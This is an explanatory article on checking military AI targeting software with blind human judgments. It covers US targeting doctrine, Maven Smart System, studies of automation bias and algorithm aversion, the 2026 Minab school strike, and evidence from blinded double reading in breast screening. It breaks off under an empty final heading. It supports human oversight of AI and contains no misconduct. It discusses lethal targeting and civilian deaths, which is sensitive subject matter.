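# Keeping a reserve of independent human targeting decisions to check machine recommendations

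## How targets are nominated, and what a reserve of human decisions would be

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and how. Armed forces have used computers in this work for decades, and several now use decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets for people to approve but do not fire weapons themselves. The people who approve a recommendation usually see it before they have formed their own view. A force could test its software for mistakes by keeping a reserve, which is a set of targeting decisions that people make without seeing the software's output.

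### The path of one target

The fullest public account of the process is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for operations that combine several US services. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering acting against. It divides the work into a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, planners compare the available weapons and other means, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and the force assesses the result. Doctrine elsewhere differs in detail. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses American, NATO and Australian versions into four phases that cover much the same ground.

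Suppose software flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition store because lorries come and go at night and a phone linked to an enemy supply officer has been active there.

The flag becomes a nomination when someone proposes that the force consider the building as a target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), any US combatant command, service or supporting agency can submit one. The standards call it a "target development nomination", which distinguishes it from a later step where units propose targets already on the approved lists for a coming round of strikes.

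Analysts then open an electronic target folder, the file of evidence on the building. They record where the building is, what it does for the enemy, how losing it would affect the enemy and, at the most advanced stage, the exact points where a weapon should land. Each command must have a quality-control process that reviews the nomination independently. Reviewers check that the folder is complete and properly documented, and return a deficient one with an explanation. A nomination that passes becomes a candidate target.

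In the next step, vetting, intelligence agencies judge whether the folder describes the target accurately. The standard list of agencies is the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain, and an agency abstains when it has no expertise or intelligence of its own on the target. A routine vote on a batch of about 20 targets takes ten working days, and agencies must answer an expedited request within 48 hours. For the warehouse, the agencies would vote on whether it really stores ammunition for this enemy, but not on whether anyone should attack it.

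Vetting is the closest thing in the ordinary process to a second opinion, but it has two limits. First, it is optional. The doctrine warns against requiring it for every target because the agencies' capacity is small, although the standards advise commanders not to skip it. Second, the agencies receive a folder that already states what the building is, so they vote on someone else's answer instead of working one out independently from the imagery.

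The next step, target validation, is to confirm that the target serves the commander's aims and that the force may lawfully attack it. The standards class validation as an operations and legal function, and vetting as an intelligence function. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander or a senior officer with delegated authority decides. The decision is made once for planning and again for engagement, because circumstances change. The warehouse might be a lawful target in principle, but families sheltering next door might rule out a strike this week. It can then go on a restricted list, with a note of the restriction and who may lift it.

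Units then choose from the lists, a board merges and ranks their choices, and the commander approves the result. After the strike, combat assessment examines how effective the force's actions were.

All this describes deliberate targeting. When a target appears during current operations, usually within the present 24-hour period, the force uses dynamic targeting, a faster sequence of finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. A vote that takes ten working days is too slow for that sequence.

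### Where the software enters and what the approving person sees

A force might use decision-support systems at almost any of these points. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets among them. Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous weapons, by contrast, work only in the execution phase. A false identification by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it, so the risk depends heavily on how those people treat the output. For the same reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", because using it assumes that the software strengthens human judgment.

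*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. In the warehouse case, a program that counts lorries would add one fact to a folder that an analyst had already chosen to open, whereas a program that nominates targets would determine which folders analysts open.

The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026, and that it let 20 people do targeting work that had once taken 2,000. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how computer-vision models find and label possible targets in satellite or drone video, with each shown inside a yellow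 box. The user can select a target, compare the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same interface. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders can also have the system produce whole target lists by chosen criteria, such as radar stations.

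More advanced systems might give analysts more information. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a scenario in which analysts receive a ranked list where every entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An officer using such a list would see the warehouse already labelled, scored and ranked against other buildings.

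### Validating a target and validating a system

Militaries use "validation" for two unrelated activities. Target validation concerns one building, while system validation tests whether the software is accurate enough for its use. The most important figures for that test are the false-nomination rate, which is the share of the machine's nominations that are not valid targets, and the miss rate, which is the share of valid targets that the machine fails to nominate. If the software flags 100 buildings in a province and 20 are not valid targets, its false-nomination rate is 20%. If the province has 160 valid targets, the software flagged 80 and missed the other 80, so its miss rate is 50%.

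Good target validation is not enough to validate the system. A diligent board might reject all 20 wrong buildings, but the software would still produce one bad nomination in five. The board would also never learn of the 80 targets the software missed, since nobody nominated them.

Testers need a reference standard to calculate either rate. This is the set of answers they treat as correct when measuring accuracy. Military software has few agreed standards. codeproject's *AI at War* cites Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS, who argue that the US Defense Department lacks a systematic framework for benchmarking AI. According to the same article, defence accounts for about 2% of all AI evaluation efforts, and that share largely excludes targeting.

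### The reserve and its three forms

A reserve would supply some of the missing answers. The force would go on using its software for most decisions and would set a portion aside for people working blind, that is, without seeing what the machine concluded. The portion could take three forms:

- **Blind double review:** a second analyst judges the warehouse from the underlying imagery and intercepts without learning what the software or the first reviewer made of it, and a third person or a panel settles any disagreement, a step known as arbitration.
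- **Nominations that begin with people:** a team searches the same district without the software, and the force then checks whether the warehouse appears on the team's list, on the machine's, or on both.
- **Test targets:** a red cell, a team told to think as an opponent or critic, builds the file of a warehouse whose true use it has fixed in advance, and testers see whether the software flags it.

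Each form of reserve produces a different kind of human decision. The second analyst answers a question about a building that someone else picked out. The searching team also decides where to look, so it may find a fuel dump that the software never flagged. The red cell decides what the right answer will be before the machine runs.

### The argument for a reserve

The case for setting up a reserve rests on five premises.

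1. *Checking a machine needs judgments whose errors the machine did not cause.* Suppose the warehouse is really a bakery's depot, and the software's mistake leads the checker to make the same one. Their agreement then gives no information about the building.
2. *Approvals given with the output in view do not supply such judgments.* An officer who has seen the label may give it more weight than it deserves, which is automation bias, or less, which is algorithm aversion. (A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel that Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, relays found mainly aversion.) On either path the output has helped to shape the verdict.
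3. *Battlefield outcomes seldom supply them.* Assessment after a strike is chiefly about what the strike achieved, and a destroyed roof may leave open what lay under it. A warehouse that the force decided not to attack yields no strike result, and neither does a target that nobody nominated.
4. *People working without the output are accurate enough to supply them.* They need not be right every time. But when they and the software disagree, the disagreement has to carry information about the software's errors and not mainly about their own.
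5. *The cost in staff and time is bearable.* Each reserved decision occupies analysts who could be doing other work, and some may delay a strike.

If all five hold, a force that relies on software to recommend targets has good reason to keep a reserve. If any one of them is false, the argument fails. For example, a reserve is unnecessary if strike results already expose most of the software's mistakes, and it can't be trusted if unaided analysts err more often than the software and on the same cases.

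### Practice, policy and proposals

The closest publicly known thing to a reserve is Experiment 3, a simulated battle that a US Air Force squadron ran at Nellis Air Force Base in June 2025. Henley (2025) describes it in an official release, *Air Force Battle Lab Advances Kill Chain*. An application built under Maven Smart System gave live recommendations to teams doing dynamic targeting, and the organisers could compare these with courses of action that operators had worked out without the tool. ExecutiveGov (2025) reads the set-up the same way. Observers recorded where the two differed so that developers could refine the algorithms. Henley credits people with "complementary strengths" such as intuition and experience, but gives no error rates for either side. Fletcher (2025), in *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets*, says the information from the human side was more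 accurate, but Henley does not report this.

The Air Force also compared software with people working without machine help in a related series, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. According to the US Department of War, the software in the second sprint produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams and was about as accurate. In the third, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which counted as viable. The colonel who directed the work told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison came with many caveats.

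These trials show that a force can organise a human-only comparison, but they fall short of a reserve in two ways. They were simulated and ended with the exercise, whereas a reserve would continue as the software changed and the enemy adapted. They also dealt largely with how to respond to a target and with what, known as courses of action, while a reserve would test the earlier judgment that the warehouse is a target at all.

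Current US policy does not fill the gap. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not decision-support systems. Human review of a machine's nomination therefore depends on the general targeting process, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff standards let commands tailor their target validation procedures as long as an authorised person makes the decision. Army doctrine also offers little guidance on the subject. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls the place of AI in the Army's targeting method "underdeveloped".

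Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* maintains that analysts verify the intelligence behind machine nominations and lawyers review it before a strike. Blanchard and Bruun worry that the last person in such a chain may still become a passive approver. Adding reviewers would not settle that disagreement if they all start from the machine's answer.

Writers on the subject have mostly proposed closer review of the machine's output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the cycle, and that one identifiable person answer for each engagement. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualifying exams for operators in lethal roles, regular certification of the units that use the software, and sending performance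 data back to testers. Neither proposal would require anyone to judge a target without seeing the machine's output.

The reserve is still only a design, but its parts are familiar. Breast-screening programmes have two people read the same mammogram, analysts nominated targets long before the software existed, and armed forces have long used red teams. No armed force appears to have publicly described a standing programme that uses any of these practices to maintain such a reserve.

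## When a human decision is independent of the machine

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for a reserve concern what kind of human judgment can test software, and whether an officer who has seen the software's output can provide it. Both depend on the idea of independence. Two judges are independent if each is no more likely to err on the cases the other gets wrong than on the rest. They can still share an office and a profession and agree most of the time.

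### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the software and a human reviewer both answer the same yes-or-no question about each building: is it a valid target? If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong equals the product of the two error rates:

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(reviewer wrong)

If each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%, of cases. Now suppose that each is still wrong 10% of the time, but that both are wrong in 6% of cases. For 1,000 buildings, the results would be:

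| | Errors independent | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Only the machine wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both right | 810 | 860 |

With independent errors, the reviewer catches 90 of the machine's 100 mistakes. With the overlap, a reviewer who is no less accurate catches 40.

The overlap also makes the software look better than it is. The two judges now agree on 920 buildings instead of 820, so a force that found agreement reassuring would trust the weaker check more. A tester who assumed that the judges were independent and equally accurate would estimate from the 80 disagreements that each had an error rate of about 4.2%, less than half the true figure. The counts alone aren't enough to tell two good judges from two mediocre ones who make the same mistakes, so the tester also needs some cases with known answers.

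Perfect independence is rare even between people who never communicate, because some cases are hard for everyone. If half the buildings are hard to judge, and each person errs on 18% of those and 2% of the easy ones, each is wrong 10% of the time overall. Both are wrong in about 1.6% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

The arithmetic supports premise 1, which requires judgments whose errors the machine did not cause, but it also suggests that the premise is too weak. Overlapping errors do the same damage whether the machine caused the human's mistake or something else caused both mistakes. Hiding the machine's output from reviewers prevents only one way of losing independence. Reviewers can also lose it by judging only cases the machine chose, drawing on the same faulty data, or having learned the job from the machine's output.

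### Seeing the output

An experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, measured how often wrong advice changes a military judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group had done the same task in an earlier survey, and the researchers included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

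Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer in each test round. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

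The main analysis covers the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the rounds with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Those shares include rounds where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public had an 18.2% chance of following it and the cadets had an 8.3% chance.

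Applying these rates to the invented figures above gives a rough estimate of the added errors. A blind reviewer would repeat 10 of the machine's 100 mistakes, so both would be wrong in 1% of cases. At the cadets' rate, showing the reviewer the machine's output would turn about eight right answers into wrong ones, and both would be wrong in about 1.8% of cases. At the public's rate, both would be wrong in about 2.8%.

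The difference between the groups may be partly due to skill. In the practice rounds, the public was right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the model controls for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure ability well.

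Every cadet's first answer in this design was blind because it came before any advice, even though the same cadet saw the advice seconds later. A force could collect blind judgments in the same way, by storing each officer's first answer and barring later edits, without keeping the officer away from the software. But an officer who knows that the machine's answer is coming may take a less careful first look, which would make the officer's answer a poorer test of the machine even though it was still blind. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that systems built to lighten mental work can also encourage people to hand over too much of their judgment.

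### Distrusting the output

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel mentioned earlier, found more aversion to algorithms than excessive trust in them, though much of the worry about military software concerns the latter. Its two experiments used a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to a commenter on Schneier's post about the study, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike.

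Aversion to the machine also destroys independence, because the officer's verdict still depends on what the machine recommended. Even so, a sceptical officer may well save lives by refusing a bad strike.

In the example of 1,000 buildings with independent errors, suppose the reviewer sees the machine's output, distrusts it, and wrongly overrules it on 90 more buildings, all of which the same reviewer would have judged correctly without seeing the output. Disagreements rise from 180 to 270, and the machine is at fault in a third of them instead of half. Seeing the output has raised the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 19%. A force that tracked only how often both are wrong would miss this, because that rate stays at 1%. In the extreme, a reviewer who rejected every nomination near a hospital would catch all the machine's false nominations there, but a tester could not tell from the rejections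 how many there were.

Explaining a machine's recommendation does not make the human decision independent, because an officer who relies on three pieces of evidence that the system selected is still starting from the machine's assessment of the case. Explanations may well improve the final decision, which is a good reason to include them in working software.

The West Point figures on aversion are weaker evidence than they look. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, counting every round in which a participant received correct AI advice and did not switch answers. That appears to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The cadet analysis covers 516 rounds, which suggests that these people were not excluded, since one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind from 236 cadets playing five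 easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem, since a switch to a wrong answer is a visible change.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Both experiments differ from a working targeting cell, and the differences do not all point the same way.

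The West Point experiment probably understates automation bias in one respect. Its advice was wrong about half the time, an error rate no force would accept from software in service. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen 200 good nominations in a row may therefore check the next one less closely than a cadet in the experiment checks the tenth aircraft.

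The cadets were also students, and they took part for a bonus of 0.1% of the points in a course. They could answer the question by comparing a picture with a guide, whereas an analyst may need days to learn what a warehouse holds. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, where a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alert. *Black Box Warfare* is closer to real work because it used serving personnel and a realistic interface, but its participants knew that nobody would die. Another commenter under Schneier's post wonders whether they behaved differently because researchers were watching.

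People dispute the field evidence that might settle the matter. The same commenter quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected combatants in Gaza. According to the passage, many operators reportedly approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with strong aversion. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

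If they are right about Lavender, the cause was policy, not the psychology of the person at the screen. Kahn and colleagues themselves note that standing procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the resulting errors would not count as an individual's automation bias. An experiment on individuals, with no commander and no queue of waiting targets, can't detect the effect of such procedures.

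The rates from these studies should therefore not go into a plan for a real force. It does seem likely to hold more widely that seeing a recommendation changes some people's verdicts, in a direction that varies with the person, the stakes and what they know about the system. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested. Radiologists' responses to AI suggestions also depend on the suggestion. This is enough for premise 2, which holds only that approvals given with the output in view are not independent. How much a force would gain by hiding the output is still unknown, and the gain could be modest if the effect in a working cell were as small as it was among the cadets.

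### Judging only the cases that the machine chose

Even a reviewer who has never seen the software's labels or scores can be influenced by it if they know that it flagged every file they are given. In the example of the province, 80 of the 100 buildings that the software flagged were valid targets. A reviewer who knows this and has only a blurred image to judge from has good reason to answer yes, but that verdict rests partly on the machine's past success. Because the machine has in effect answered yes to every file it flagged, a reviewer who leans towards yes on doubtful files is leaning towards the machine's answer.

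A force could weaken the effect by mixing in buildings that the software passed over, so that a file's presence in the pile is only weak evidence that the software recommended it. The added buildings would have to look like plausible targets, because reviewers would recognize an isolated farmhouse as filler.

The amount of evidence can reveal the software's output even to a reviewer who has not seen it. Suppose the software flagged a warehouse on Monday and a drone watched it for the rest of the week. The reviewer now has 40 hours of video of the warehouse, but only two satellite photographs of the unflagged building next in the pile. Trimming the warehouse's file to match would conceal the output again, but it would also remove the best evidence, and the reviewer would probably make more mistakes. It is not obvious whether a tester should prefer a blind reviewer or a better-informed one.

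A pile made up only of the software's selections also gives no information about its miss rate.

### Drawing on the same faulty data: the Minab school

Two analysts who study the same photographs can still err on different ones, so sharing data is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the data are wrong in a way that neither analyst can see.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Just Security identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war. In July, according to AP (2026), the US government had not directly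 accepted blame or released formal findings.

The evidence that old records were involved is strong. The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026), citing people who knew the preliminary findings, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency coding that reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war, still marked the school building as a military target. Satellite images show that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. Three public entrances had opened, the watchtowers were gone, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

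Some people had the chance to correct the record. An analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The targeting platform also produced alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

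Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that in September the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict. Crust News reports that the mission found that anyone checking the site could have recognised it as a school, and that it considered the neglect of the target records worse than negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

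The role of AI is much less clear. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts behind the target lists. They said the compound was a fixed site, probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. In October, Bloomberg reported that an unpublished Pentagon investigation had reached a different conclusion. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the investigation found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, and officials planned to withhold it until after the US elections of 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

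The two accounts may both be true. People could have failed to update the record, and others could later have relied on software that used it. But there is no public finding that software nominated the school, or that anyone relied on a particular AI output. The Decoder reports that the AI model Claude, running in Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them. Minab is therefore only weak evidence about automation bias, though it is firm evidence about what stale data can do.

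It is also a hard case for a reserve. If a reviewer working blind had received only the school's existing file, the old coding would have pointed to a military building, just as it would for any software using the same database. Albergotti similarly argues that the people who checked the list before the strike had little reason to doubt it, because their information was outdated. A reviewer who began with a current image would have seen the sports field. A reviewer who received both the image and the old coding might have trusted the coding over the image.

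A small number of such records is enough to produce the 6% overlap in the earlier table. Suppose 58 of 1,000 files contain a stale entry that misleads both the machine and the reviewer, and each makes 42 unrelated mistakes on the other files. Each is then wrong in 10% of cases, and both are wrong in about 6%. Showing reviewers the machine's output would produce far less overlap at the cadets' rate. With these invented proportions, a force would gain more from giving reviewers fresh sources than from hiding the machine's answer.

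The analyst's 2019 note was the kind of judgment a reserve is supposed to supply, because the analyst had looked at the site and disagreed with the record years before the campaign. The note was correct, but it changed nothing because nobody compared it with the target list.

### Learning the job from the machine

Finally, a reviewer can lose independence long before opening a file. Suppose an analyst joined after the software arrived and learned what an ammunition store looks like by confirming the boxes the software drew. The software treats lorries at night as a strong sign of ammunition, and the analyst has picked up the same rule. A supervisor asks the analyst for a blind judgment of the warehouse, using fresh imagery of a building that a person selected. The analyst has seen none of the software's output on this building. But if the warehouse is really a bakery's depot, with vans that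 leave before dawn, the analyst and the software will probably both get it wrong.

Human decisions can also influence the machine. Software trained on the past decisions of experienced analysts may inherit their mistakes, so a veteran who has never used the system could still share its errors. Premise 1 therefore needs the stricter requirement that the human's errors coincide with the machine's no more often than chance and the difficulty of the cases would explain.

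This part of the argument is based on reasoning about how people and software learn, not on measurements of targeting staff. The West Point experiment could not have detected the effect, because its participants learned the task from a guide and from practice rounds that gave them the right answers.

Aviation offers a partial parallel. Kahn describes how pilots moved from constant manual control to supervising automatic systems. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer is more reliable at that moment than even an elite pilot. The rule makes launches safer, but it also means pilots don't practice the computer's task during launches. A pilot who had never done that task by hand would be a poor judge of how well the computer does it.

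Targeting staff could end up in the same position, even if the software improves their everyday work. Analysts who learned to find targets before the software arrived will eventually retire, so a force that wants independent judgments in ten years will have to keep training some people without it.

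## Blinded second reading between human readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides a large body of evidence on how blinding affects a second human opinion. In many European countries, two people read every mammogram, and the programme later learns which women had cancer. Some programmes show the second reader the first reader's opinion, and others hide it. Comparing the two shows how much one person's judgement sways another's when no machine is involved. This matters for a reserve because a colleague's opinion, like a machine's recommendation, could compromise an independent check.

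### How double reading works

Each reader decides whether to call the woman back for further tests or leave her until the next routine screen. A reading takes about 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). When the readers disagree, some programmes call the woman back, while others use arbitration or have the two readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus. The guidelines conditionally recommend double reading with consensus or arbitration over a single reader. They suggest formal blinding for research but take no position on it for routine work.

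Arbitration reduces the number of call-backs. Radiology Business reports that among more than 805,000 women in England, first readers flagged 4.76% for call-back and the two readers together flagged 6.19%, but the programme called back only 4.08% after arbitration. More than 8% of the cancers would have gone undetected without the second reader.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) describes the usual English practice, in which the arbitration panel can see both readers' decisions and any diagrams they drew of suspicious areas. Of five UK screening services described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), four let the second reader see the first reader's opinion and one did not.

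For women called back, the reference standard is further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy. For the others, researchers count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. Programme sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught, so a sensitivity of 83% means a miss rate of 17%.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) report that the first readers of 99,013 Dutch screens called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The blinded second readers flagged another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. They therefore added about 7.5 call-backs for each extra cancer found, compared with about 4.8 per cancer for the first readers. The extra invasive cancers were more often low-grade, and some might never have harmed the woman.

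This series can't show what effect blinding had, because every second reader was blinded. The blinding was also incomplete, since both radiologists could see whether the person who took the images would have called the woman back.

### Hiding the first opinion

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found only one earlier study that directly compared blinded and unblinded second reading in a screening programme. It ran in the south of the Netherlands from July 2009 to July 2011. The radiologists alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded second reading, with 44,491 screens read blinded and 42,996 unblinded. The programme called back every woman on whom the two readers disagreed.

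Programme sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without. For every 1,000 women screened, blinding would result in 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but also 4.4 more call-backs. The increase in cancers found at screening could alone be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be. Blinding also more than doubled the rate of disagreement, from about 8 to about 19 per 1,000 screens.

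The programme alternated monthly between the two arrangements for two years, so the women and the radiologists are unlikely to have differed much between the two sets of months. This makes the comparison good evidence about cause and effect.

Cooper and colleagues' own study is much larger but isolates the effect of blinding less well. It covers 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014, all under a system that arbitrated disagreements between readers. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second by showing only the word "Entered".

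When the first reader called a woman back, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases with blinding and 33.0% without. When the first reader had cleared the woman, blinding made almost no difference. On first screens, second readers flagged about 2.3% of these women either way.

The final results differed from the Dutch ones:

| | Netherlands | England |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for blinding | Alternate months | Choice of centres and readers |
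| Result of a disagreement | Call-back | Arbitration |
| Call-backs, blinded and unblinded | 3.3% and 2.8% | 3.96% and 4.16% |
| Sensitivity, blinded and unblinded | 83% and 76% | 82.4% and 82.6% |
| Share of call-backs that found cancer, blinded and unblinded | 22% and 23% | 22.1% and 20.6% |

The sensitivities are comparable only within each country, because the Dutch researchers followed women for two years and the English researchers for three. In England, blinding was associated with fewer call-backs and no clear change in the number of cancers found.

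Blinding may not explain all of the English difference. First readers called back 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when not, even though they had no earlier opinion to copy in either case. The likely problem is confounding, meaning that the groups being compared differed in other ways that affected the result. Of the 43 centres, 14 almost always blinded the second reader and 23 almost never did, so the study was largely comparing one set of centres with another. Those that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or served different groups of women. Cooper and colleagues add that first readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their opinion.

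To deal with this problem, they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between centres and readers, and for the woman's age and whether it was her first screen. They also repeated the analysis at the six centres that used both arrangements, which had screened 179,573 women, and found similar results. This makes confounding by centre less likely to explain the whole difference, but confounding within a centre remains possible because readers there could still choose when to use blinding.

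### Why call-backs rose in one country and fell in the other

The two programmes treated disagreements differently. In the Dutch one, a single reader's suspicion was enough to call a woman back, so second readers could change the number of call-backs only by flagging women the first reader had cleared. Blinding raised the number of call-backs. If the first readers behaved the same way in the blinded and unblinded months, the second readers must have been more willing to flag a woman when they did not know a colleague had cleared her.

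In England, a woman usually went straight to further tests if the second reader copied a colleague's decision to call her back, but if the second reader disagreed, the case went to arbitration, where a panel might dismiss the call-back. Blinding led to more disagreements, so arbiters saw more call-backs that they could overturn.

By a rough calculation, this could account for the size of the English difference. First readers call back about 52 of every 1,000 women, and second readers object to 5.6 percentage points more of those call-backs when blinded, which sends about three more cases to arbitration. Counts in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) imply that arbiters called back at least 23% of the women on whom readers disagreed. If arbiters treated the three extra cases the same way, they would dismiss about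 two of them, which matches the actual difference of two call-backs per 1,000 women. The match may be partly luck, since first readers were already calling back fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

### Whose opinion readers follow

One study suggests that the first reader's influence depends on who that reader is. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from one service in north-east Scotland. The second reader began each case blinded but could choose to reveal the first reader's opinion and identity. Second readers agreed more with colleagues who were more experienced than themselves than with those who were less experienced.

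For four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test, agreement with the same partners changed significantly depending on who read first. The order should not matter if readers work independently, so this suggests that the first opinion influenced the second, although the service kept no record of when second readers looked at the first opinion.

The researchers found no measurable harm to patients. Pairs who agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration, but did not differ significantly in the number of cancers they found or in their call-back rates. However, the study had little power to detect harm, because its 712 cancers were spread over 81 pairs, or about nine per pair. It also had no data on interval cancers, so cancers that both readers missed would not appear in its results.

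The study's measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is also a poor fit for screening. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When readers clear nearly every woman, chance agreement is very high, and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Quinn and colleagues show how this can mislead, using data on 401,682 women from the same English trial that Cooper and colleagues used. Among women at their first screen, blinded readers agreed on 93.6% of those without cancer, with a kappa of 0.59, but on 89.8% of those with cancer, with a higher kappa of 0.79. Some of the variation between the Scottish pairs may therefore reflect how often they called women back, which ranged from 1.4% to 7.9%. The comparisons in which the same two people swapped places are less affected by this problem.

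### Mistakes that blinded readers share

Quinn and colleagues' counts also suggest that blinded readers do not err independently. Their data include 6,856 women with a cancer diagnosis, but 2,504 of these cancers were found only at the next screening round and may not have been visible earlier. If neither reader flagged any of those 2,504 women, excluding them leaves 4,352 cancers, of which the first reader missed 839 and the second missed 683. Both readers missed 421 of these cancers, compared with the roughly 130 expected if their errors were independent.

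These readers reported that they had not seen each other's opinions, so copying is unlikely to explain the overlap. Some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and the readers had similar training and looked at the same images. Blinding keeps the first opinion from influencing the second, but it doesn't help either reader see a cancer that barely shows on the images.

### What arbitration keeps and loses

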